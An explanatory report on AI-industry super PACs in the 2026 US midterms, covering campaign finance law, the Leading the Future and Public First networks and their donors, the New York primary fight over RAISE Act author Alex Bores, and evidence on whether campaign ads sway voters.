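# Should AI industry super PACs spend heavily against candidates who favor AI regulation?

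## Who is spending, what they want and what the law allows

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. In August 2025, investors and executives from the artificial intelligence industry launched one named Leading the Future, with more than $100 million pledged. It set out to help candidates who want light national rules for AI and to oppose those who push state AI laws. A rival network, Public First, followed months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Both networks spent on the 2026 midterm elections, most heavily on a New York primary where they fought over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law.

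Whether the AI industry should spend heavily against candidates who favor regulation depends on whether the spending is legal, whether it serves the donors' interests, and whether it is good for AI policy and democracy. These questions are easy to confuse, and the legal one is the most settled.

### What the law allows

Federal law caps gifts to candidates, because a candidate who takes a large sum may owe something in return, but not independent spending, which is done without coordinating with a candidate. In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government may not limit a corporation's independent spending on political speech. The majority reasoned that without coordination there is no trade of money for favors to prevent. Two months later, in *SpeechNow v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the caps on gifts to groups that only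 spend independently, reasoning that if the spending does not corrupt, neither do the gifts that fund it. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign money, has a template letter for new super PACs that cites *SpeechNow* as the ground for raising unlimited funds.

Individuals, corporations, unions and other PACs may give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. Individual donors must be citizens or green card holders, according to Political Law Briefing's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026), a memo for people who want to start one. Super PACs spend the money mostly on independent expenditures, which the FEC's *Other filers* defines as spending on messages that expressly advocate the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate and are not coordinated with any candidate.

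"Independent" here means only independent of the candidates. The spending does not become unlawful because a donor has a large commercial stake in the outcome, or because the committee announces in advance whom it will attack and over which bill. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) attacks this arrangement at length, mainly on the grounds that the law permits too much. The Center, an advocacy group, wants to overturn the arrangement. It also wants stricter enforcement of the ban on coordination, the rule a super PAC could in practice break.

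Super PACs must report their donors' names to the FEC, along with the dates and amounts of their donations. Nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code generally don't have to. As the news outlet NOTUS explained, these nonprofits can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and praise or criticize the candidate's record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", the group usually only has to file an annual tax return showing the total it raised. But a nonprofit that expressly advocates a candidate's defeat may have to report to the FEC, and the FEC's *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees* notes that a court decision, *CREW v. FEC*, changed what such nonprofits must disclose.

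A donor who wants to stay anonymous can also give to a nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, so the original donor's name isn't disclosed. Campaign lawyers call this "dark money", and each of the two AI networks includes a nonprofit that could supply it.

### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future is a set of federal and state super PACs and nonprofits led by two strategists, according to its launch announcement, reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (Georgia CEO, 2025). Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Republicans. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, the former governor of New York. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley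 push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose success Leading the Future hoped to repeat.

The lead committee does little advertising itself. It passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and to American Mission, which works in Republican ones. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an entry in a tracker of technology money in politics, also lists Building the Future, which began running ads in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favor data centers. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million by the spring on ads for federal rather than state regulation.

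Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC, has very few donors. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.1 million in contributions from August to December 2025. Half came from the management company of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, and the committee attributed that $25 million equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. In February 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million, for a total of $25 million each.

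Two other backers named at the launch gave far less, and to the affiliates. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale Enterprises, the investor Joe Lonsdale's company, gave $250,000 to American Mission. Four people therefore supplied about 99 percent of the money that the network's federal super PACs disclosed, although the network said at its launch that it represented "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators".

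The filing does not list OpenAI as a donor. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company said in June that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has any view into its operations. The statement does not discuss gifts to nonprofits, though there is no evidence that OpenAI gave to Build American AI. Campaign Legal Center nonetheless counts OpenAI among the developers and individuals who together gave over $180 million to AI super PACs and nonprofits, although OpenAI's president, rather than the company, donated to Leading the Future.

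Meta, the owner of Facebook, has its own super PACs. They are separate from both networks, and the sums given here exclude their money. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* groups them with the other pro-AI committees.

### How much Leading the Future raised

Press reports have put the total anywhere from $50 million to $140 million. Most of these figures are correct, but they count different things.

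| Sum | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | August 2025 | Commitments at launch | Georgia CEO |
| $125 million | Second half of 2025 | The network's own total, nonprofits included | NOTUS |
| $50.3 million | To December 31, 2025 | Receipts of the lead committee, with interest | Leading the Future |
| More than $140 million | Spring 2026 | The network's own total | Axios |
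| $75.5 million | To March 31, 2026 | Receipts of the lead committee | Transformer |
| $80.8 million | 2026 cycle | Three super PACs added together | Citation Needed |

The $140 million comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, and the $75.5 million from FEC data in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Citation Needed's $80.8 million appears to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when Leading the Future passed it to Think Big. Without that double count, outside money in the three super PACs comes to about $76 million. Adding up each committee's receipts would cause the same error, because $24.5 million of the $25.0 million that Think Big had taken in by mid-October came from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big*.

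That leaves some $64 million of the announced $140 million with no public record. Part of it presumably went to Build American AI and to state committees. Part may never have been cash at all, and the figures for the end of 2025 point that way. The network then claimed to have raised $125 million and to have $70 million in hand, which implies that it had already spent $55 million. Yet the lead committee had paid out only about $1 million beyond its transfers to the two affiliates, and those affiliates had spent almost nothing. Either the nonprofit went through some $50 million in its first months or the $125 million included promises. The $25 million that arrived from Andreessen and Horowitz in February would fit a promise already counted. (NOTUS also mentioned a $5 million transfer to Build American AI, but the lead committee's reported spending leaves no room for it.)

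No comparable gift seems to have followed. The committee's cash fell from about $51 million in March to $31.5 million in June, after it had sent $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it finished the election with just over $20 million. The reliable figure for money from named donors is $76 million, while the $140 million figure is the network's own claim.

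### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, founded Public First. A news roundup by the Institute for Family Studies described its purpose at the launch as countering the industry's $100 million. Its structure resembles its opponent's, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Unlike its opponent, it has a nonprofit at its center, Public First Action, which holds most of the money.

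On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. The company wrote about public education and policy, and mentioned no restriction on how the group could use the money. Reporters took it for election money, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced a further $20 million and wrote that both donations, $40 million in total, "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government.

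It is unclear how much this condition matters. Between April and June the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then spending heavily for Bores. If Anthropic's condition held, that money came from other donors. They could have given enough to cover it, since Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had given only its initial $20 million. But a group that can pay for its educational work with restricted money has more unrestricted money left for elections. The condition also makes the election spending harder to trace, because it rules out the one large donor whose name is public.

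Anthropic's staff did give to elections directly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, which raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees. The PAC passed nearly all of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC. With the nonprofit's $10 million included, roughly three quarters of what Jobs and Democracy PAC received from its network in those months came from donors whom voters could not identify.

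Leading the Future does better on this test because its super PACs drew nearly all their money from four named people, though its nonprofit may have undisclosed donors. The networks are closer in size than they appear in FEC filings. Anthropic's July gift would take Public First Action's announced total past $100 million, but that total is also self-reported, and outsiders can't check it.

### What the two networks want

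Their central dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can write such a law as a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. A second attempt that year also failed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens but keep general state laws that protect children, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The plan would also leave AI to each sector's existing regulators instead of creating a new rulemaking body.

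Leading the Future wants one national framework in place of state-by-state rules. Public First also wants a federal framework, but it opposes preempting state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", according to Anthropic's February announcement. The two groups disagree about what safeguards a national law should include before it replaces state laws.

Public First is more specific than Leading the Future about the duties of AI developers. It wants companies that build the most powerful models to be open about how they manage risks, and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic, speaking for itself, now goes further and would let governments block the release of dangerous models. Leading the Future's launch announcement opposed policies that "stifle innovation" and named no safety duty that the network would accept. Its leaders have since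 promised to back a framework that protects "the safety of users, families, and communities", but that goal is so general that it is hard to object to or to hold anyone to.

Leading the Future presents light regulation as the way to stay ahead of China, while Public First asks for export controls on advanced chips. Both promise to look after American workers, and Stewart's talk of protecting children resembles Leading the Future's talk of families.

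Leading the Future does not oppose everyone who favors regulating AI. In May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The network says it targets politicians who would "unduly" constrain the industry, and in practice it has worried most about those who would do so through the states. The RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety duties for the developers of the most advanced models, was close to a typical example of the kind of regulation that worries it.

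## The fight over Alex Bores in New York's 12th District

### The law that made Bores a target

Alex Bores worked in technology for almost a decade before he won a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. He doubted that Congress would turn the AI companies' voluntary safety promises into law, so he drafted a state bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and worked on it with Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn. The bill required major AI companies to run safety checks on their models and publish the results. It was aimed at disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do $1 billion in damage. Bores repeatedly revised the bill with industry contacts and dropped some of the provisions they disliked most, including third-party audits, according to Politico's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). The legislature passed the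 bill by huge margins in June 2025.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, with further amendments. The law covers only the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each must publish a yearly framework explaining how it assesses and reduces risks, and disclose any serious safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. The state's attorney general can sue companies that fail to report or that make false statements. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reports that the sponsors had wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, but accepted $1 million and $3 million to match California's law more closely. The final law mostly requires disclosure, and companies write their own safety plans.

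Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the amended one. It still named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, a month before Hochul signed the bill, and accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). The network also called the RAISE Act an example of the "patchwork" of state laws that it wanted Congress to replace.

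The race was a good opportunity to make an example of a candidate who favored AI regulation, because Jerry Nadler was retiring after decades in the seat and Manhattan is full of journalists. Spending against Bores was less likely to elect an opponent of regulation, since the district is one of the most Democratic in the country and Micah Lasher, the assemblyman who became his main rival, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

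### What the ads were about

The first ad was about AI and came out in December, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill. Over ominous music, it described a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would crush innovation and cost New York jobs. It also tried to make Bores look like a crank. It mentioned his ties to effective altruists, a philanthropic movement some of whose members fear AI could threaten humanity's survival, and cut to Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's disgraced cryptocurrency donor, in an orange jumpsuit.

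The second ad, in January 2026, turned from AI to Bores's years at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". ICE raids and a fatal shooting by ICE agents in Minnesota were leading the news at the time, and Bores, like most of his rivals, wanted to abolish the agency. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, had spent nearly $120,000 on the AI ad and had already reported spending $326,000 on this one, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Another ad, in February, was about donations to Bores from Palantir employees.

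Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, told Politico that Palantir was "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that the network would run whatever campaign was "most effective". Bores had predicted this approach before the first ad appeared, since polls showed broad support for AI safety rules.

Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter that called the ICE claim false and defamatory. He worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019 and by the end was one of a few people leading its federal business. He said he never worked on the ICE contract, and his campaign said he had refused to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. The ad went further than the known facts. City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) confirmed that his time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract but reported no evidence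 that he worked on it.

Bores's own account also has a weakness. He said in 2022 that he quit when Palantir decided to renew the contract without the safeguards he wanted, but the renewal came in August 2019, five months after he left for another job. By then, critics inside and outside the company had been objecting to the contract for about two years. His campaign says he expected the renewal.

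The attack also opened Leading the Future to a charge of hypocrisy, because one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big. That is true of the disclosed gifts, but it does little to answer the charge.

### How Bores and his allies responded

Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. When Leading the Future said it would spend millions against him for wanting to regulate AI, he said, "I just basically forward that to my constituents." The week before the vote, Bores (2026) presented the race in *The Nation* as a test of whether Americans would get any say in how AI develops. The attention probably helped him raise money. In the last quarter of 2025, he raised about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups and $364,000 from employees of major AI labs, by Politico's count. He also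 had more ordinary support, including the endorsement of the state AFL-CIO, the main union federation.

Outside help for Bores came later, when Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, released its first ad for him in February. It also focused on the money in the race: "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat." By early March, Public First's network had spent about $600,000 for Bores, compared with $1.95 million from Leading the Future. By mid-June, the groups supporting him had spent more than $10 million.

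Two smaller super PACs also spent money on the race. An Anthropic employee provided most of the early funding for Dream NYC, which ran an ad about Think Big's donors. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, put $3.5 million into You Can Push Back. Larsen said his decision "resulted directly" from threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation, so Leading the Future provoked at least some of the spending for Bores.

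The help complicated Bores's message. He had been running as the man the AI billionaires wanted to stop, and now other AI money was paying for much of the advertising that supported him. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* that Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson and another candidate, told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, answered that his side had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. Carson may well be right, but voters could not check his claim.

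### Counting the money

Reported totals differ mainly because the sources count different groups. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a digest of FEC data and press coverage, counts every AI-aligned super PAC. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) counts only the Leading the Future and Public First networks. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) also covers groups with no declared interest in AI.

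| Sum | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $8.15 million | Leading the Future's spending against Bores | AInauten |
| $19.26 million | All safety-aligned super PACs for Bores | AInauten |
| $21.3 million | The two main networks, for and against Bores | Sledge |
| $21 million | Five groups for Bores, as counted by Leading the Future | Janssen |
| $10 million | Michael Bloomberg's money for Lasher | City & State |
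| More than $3 million | Nuestro PAC's spending against Lasher | City & State |

The first and third rows together imply that Public First's network spent about $13 million on Bores. The other roughly $6 million in the second row came from Larsen and smaller allies. Leading the Future's figure of $21 million is somewhat higher than the FEC-based count, possibly because it includes a group like Nuestro PAC. Nuestro PAC says it represents Latino interests, but one of its large donors had recently received money from a fund of former Google head Eric Schmidt, and City & State suspected a link to the AI fight. Leading the Future also called all five groups "dark-money" super PACs, which is wrong for Larsen's, whose only donor was publicly known.

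Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the primary, about a fifth of it from Leading the Future. Including Nuestro PAC's spending, roughly $22 million favored Bores over Lasher and $18 million favored Lasher over Bores. The description of Bores as a lone candidate overwhelmed by industry money is therefore much more accurate for the winter than for June.

Leading the Future also spent late. It had spent $2.4 million against Bores by early April, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026), so about 70 percent of the money went out in the last eleven weeks.

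### The polls and the result

In March both networks gave their private polls to Transformer, which published them in *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Public First's poll had Bores in first, one point ahead of Lasher. Leading the Future's had Bores in third with 11 percent. A poll for George Conway, a lawyer and Trump critic who was also running, also gave Bores 11 percent. Lasher won on June 23.

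| Candidate | Public First poll, March | Leading the Future poll, March | Result, June 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 10% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | Under 10% |

The results, from Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026), are vote shares with most ballots counted. Four other candidates split the rest. Campaigns and their allies tend to release polls that suit them, and these two polls can't both have been right about Lasher. Little in either suggested that Schlossberg's support would collapse.

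### Who got what they wanted

Leading the Future targeted Bores, and he lost. But he had seven opponents, including a very strong one in Lasher. Nadler, Lasher's former boss, endorsed him in February. Bloomberg, for whom Lasher had also worked, paid for $10 million of support. Lasher had long ties to the party establishment and a base on the Upper West Side, while Bores's base was on the East Side. Prediction markets had Lasher well ahead in March, before most of the attack money was spent. Months earlier, a person familiar with AI political spending had told Politico that the network could "defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory."

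Asked about the loss, Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, thinks the attacks backfired. Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Nguyen (2026) made a similar argument in May in *AI tried to bury this politician*. The argument has some merit. Few state legislators get national coverage in a House primary, and Bores got it because a $100 million super PAC had singled him out.

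The polls don't show a backlash, though. Bores gained 15 points between Public First's March poll and the election, and Lasher gained 20. Measured from Leading the Future's poll, Bores gained 24 and Lasher 33. Both men rose as voters made up their minds and left Schlossberg, and Lasher, whom the network had not attacked, rose more. Some of Bores's gain presumably also came from $19 million of advertising in his favor. Separating the effect of the attacks from the effect of the response would require a similar race in which only one side spent, and there isn't one. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, called the primary the only election up to then in which both AI camps had fought over the same seat.

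The policy outcome is easier to judge. Leading the Future spent $8 million, and the seat still went to Lasher, who supports the RAISE Act, the law the group had objected to. He also supports a moratorium on building data centers, and after winning he pledged to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

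Public First did not get the result it wanted either, in Kovacevich's view. Its backers wanted to say they had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion", he told Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Failing to elect one is a loss for them, since a member who writes AI rules and makes them a priority helps their cause more than one who only votes for them. It is also the best argument that Leading the Future gained something, whether or not its ads were the reason. Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". If so, his network spent about $13 million on a race between two candidates it found acceptable.

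## What election results and experiments show about the effect on voters

The Bores race drew more AI money than any other, but one primary with eight candidates can't show how such spending affects voters in general. AI super PACs also spent in dozens of other races, and political scientists have run many experiments on campaign persuasion.

### Where the money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The figure comes from Citation Needed's tracker and covers smaller groups as well as the two main networks. It is about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion in outside spending that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* counts for that year's House and Senate races.

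Most of the AI money went into primaries. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on them, 42 percent of it on the fight over Bores. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to general elections that independent raters considered competitive. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by October 26, and its network still had $34 million. Stan reported that Leading the Future's final general-election spending was about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

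Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks held back because they had realized how unpopular AI had become. There are also simpler reasons to prefer primaries. In a safe seat, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it. Focusing on primaries also lets a group that wants friends in both parties avoid the fight over which party wins the House.

### Why win rates mislead

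By July, most of the candidates whom the two networks backed had won. Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all of them had won except Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed.

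Public First's record looks much worse in dollars. It had spent $20 million by then, including about $13 million on Bores by Sledge's count, or about $15 million by Sataua's. On those figures, it had spent between 65 and 75 percent of its money on the one candidate who lost.

Leading the Future's record is weak evidence that its spending sways voters, because many of its candidates were likely to win anyway. Its first victories came in March, in two Texas primaries and one in North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described all three as Republican seats whose primary winners would almost certainly go to Congress. One of the Texans, Jessica Steinmann, had President Trump's endorsement as well as $500,000 of support from the network, so it is hard to tell how much the money helped.

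The candidate with more money usually wins, partly because donors like to back candidates who already look strong. One strategist told Fortune (2026) that the statistic "reflects selection as much as persuasion." Christopher Lee, who used to work for the House Democrats' campaign committee, said the committee spent money on races because they were already competitive.

The clearest numbers come from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model. Fairshake said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, split the races by how close they were. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56 percent). Her overall total is 84 of 92, or 91 percent, almost exactly the rate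 that Fairshake advertised. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it backing candidates who lost.

A super PAC could get a perfect score in those 74 races without changing a single vote. It could also raise its overall win rate as high as it liked by backing more favorites, since a small sum spent on a race is enough to claim a win.

White (2026) similarly concludes in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that AI and crypto super PACs won the races their candidates were sure to win, but spent most of their money in competitive races on the losing side. In the twelve competitive general elections that had a winner by the next morning, the side backed by the two industries lost nine, with $74.7 million spent on losers and $28.3 million on winners. These totals are weak evidence about AI money, though, because crypto groups spent about $64 million of the losing money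 on a single Senate race in Ohio.

Reports on the Illinois primaries in March also combine AI and crypto spending. The two industries spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). Crypto groups spent at least $12.8 million of that total on failed attempts to stop two candidates.

### The closest races in November

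Only a few races remain when AI money is separated from other spending. The table combines White's and Sataua's race-by-race accounts. The vote shares are from November 4, the day after the election, and some of the spending totals include what the groups spent in the primaries.

| Race | What the money was for | Source of the money | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | For Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future network | $4.1–4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
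| Montana 1 | For Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future network | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1 | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future network | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| North Carolina 1 | Against Buckhout | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25 | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future network | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
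| Florida 25 | For Scott Singer (R) | Public First network | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Colorado 8 | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First network | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2 | For Rhett Marques (R) | Public First network | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | For Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First network | $263,000–274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

In these races, three of Leading the Future's four candidates lost, and about 95 percent of its money went to losers. Its one winner, Moskowitz, ran in a district that White does not count as competitive. Public First got the result it wanted in two of four races, but about two thirds of its money went to losers. In Colorado, it also had help from Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, which had spent $977,000 on the Democrat, Manny Rutinel, in the primary.

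Alliance for a Better Future, which White calls a conservative AI group, did worse than either network. It spent just over $1 million for the Republican in Michigan's Senate race, $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine and smaller sums in Iowa and Kansas, and all four candidates lost.

The sources give different totals for South Carolina, apparently because they count different things. White gives nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham's runoff and general election. She took over the seat in July after her brother, Lindsey Graham, died, and Citation Needed separately lists $374,286 that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent on him. Adding that to White's figure gives about $4.5 million, the total in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Sataua's $4.8 million may include later filings. At one point in October, the tracker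 showed only $1.2 million from American Mission for Darline Graham, so most of the money arrived in the last weeks.

### The national swing to Democrats

Democrats took control of both the House and the Senate (Hallas, 2026, *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028*). That alone could explain nearly every result in the table. Democrats won all six races between a Democrat and a Republican, regardless of which AI network paid for ads or which side it took. Ricketts, the only Republican in the table who won, ran against an independent.

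Republicans also lost close races in which AI super PACs had not spent money. Mike Lawler in New York and Zach Nunn in Iowa both lost, and Citation Needed's *Elections* lists them among the candidates with no AI super PAC money in their races. The Cook Political Report had rated Lawler's seat a toss-up and Nunn's as leaning Democratic.

The swing also makes one side of the AI fight look more persuasive than it may have been. By Rouhandeh's count, groups friendly to the industry spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while groups skeptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. In a good year for Democrats, the skeptics were bound to do better. (Those totals seem to leave out candidates who had already lost their primaries, since the money for Bores alone would exceed the $11 million that Rouhandeh counts in support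 from the skeptics.)

Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, was the skeptics' main target. He lost to Sherrod Brown, but he had become more critical of data centers during the campaign and had sponsored a bill to protect electricity customers from their costs. The skeptics spent less than $10 million against all their targets combined, while crypto groups spent $64 million to help Husted. His loss is poor evidence that either group's spending sways voters.

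The South Carolina race is the strongest evidence for a backlash against AI money. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline", built a website around the name and repeated it throughout the campaign. An outside group said in an ad that data centers were paying for Graham's campaign in return for light regulation. A New York Times/Siena poll showed the race tied at 48 percent on October 28, and Andrews won by more than four points in a strongly Republican state.

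The attack may well have helped. But Graham had also said in a debate that "we need to build data centers", so Andrews could have run against her on the issue without any super PAC spending. Democrats were also winning in unlikely places that year, whether or not they had an AI donor to run against. In Kansas, another Republican state, a Democrat flipped a Senate seat where AI groups had spent only $81,000.

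Many of the ads did not tell voters much about AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams, a candidate in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, another ad called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". An ad for Gober that the Texas Tribune (2026) described in April did not mention AI explicitly. Votes for either man therefore don't show what voters think of state AI laws.

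### What experiments have measured

Experiments avoid the problem that money tends to go to likely winners, because researchers choose at random which voters get a message. They then compare those voters' choices or opinions with those of people who did not get it. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

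"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" found that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, almost no effect on whom people vote for in general elections, with two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find voters who would care. Messages sent long before the election also had an effect when researchers measured it right away, but that effect faded before the vote. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

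Because television ads are hard to assign at random, *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compares places over time as the balance of ads changed, and neighboring counties that saw different ads because a television market boundary ran between them. It covers elections between 2000 and 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. Ads had an effect at every level, but the effect was much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races. The ads worked mainly by changing people's minds, rather than by getting a party's own supporters to vote.

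These two papers disagree less than they seem to. Most people know a good deal about presidential candidates but little about candidates for the House or state offices, so an ad can add more to what voters know in the smaller races. In a House primary, the candidates are little known and party labels don't distinguish them. If AI money can sway voters anywhere, it should be in House primaries, where the networks spent most of it.

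Experiments also give reason to doubt that better targeting or a cleverer script would make ads much more persuasive. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports tests of 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Seeing an ad moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for attack and positive ads, and in the primaries and the general election. But the ads were about nationally famous people, and each test measured the effect of a single exposure. The results may not apply to a House candidate whom voters barely know and who faces millions of dollars of repeated ads.

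### Could the ads have decided New York's 12th District?

Lasher beat Bores by about 4 points, 39 percent to 35. If the attack ads moved voters from Bores to Lasher, each switch changed the gap by two votes, so the ads decided the race only if they moved more than about 2 percent of all voters. In that case, Bores would have had at least 37 percent without the ads, and they moved about one in every 18 of his supporters to Lasher.

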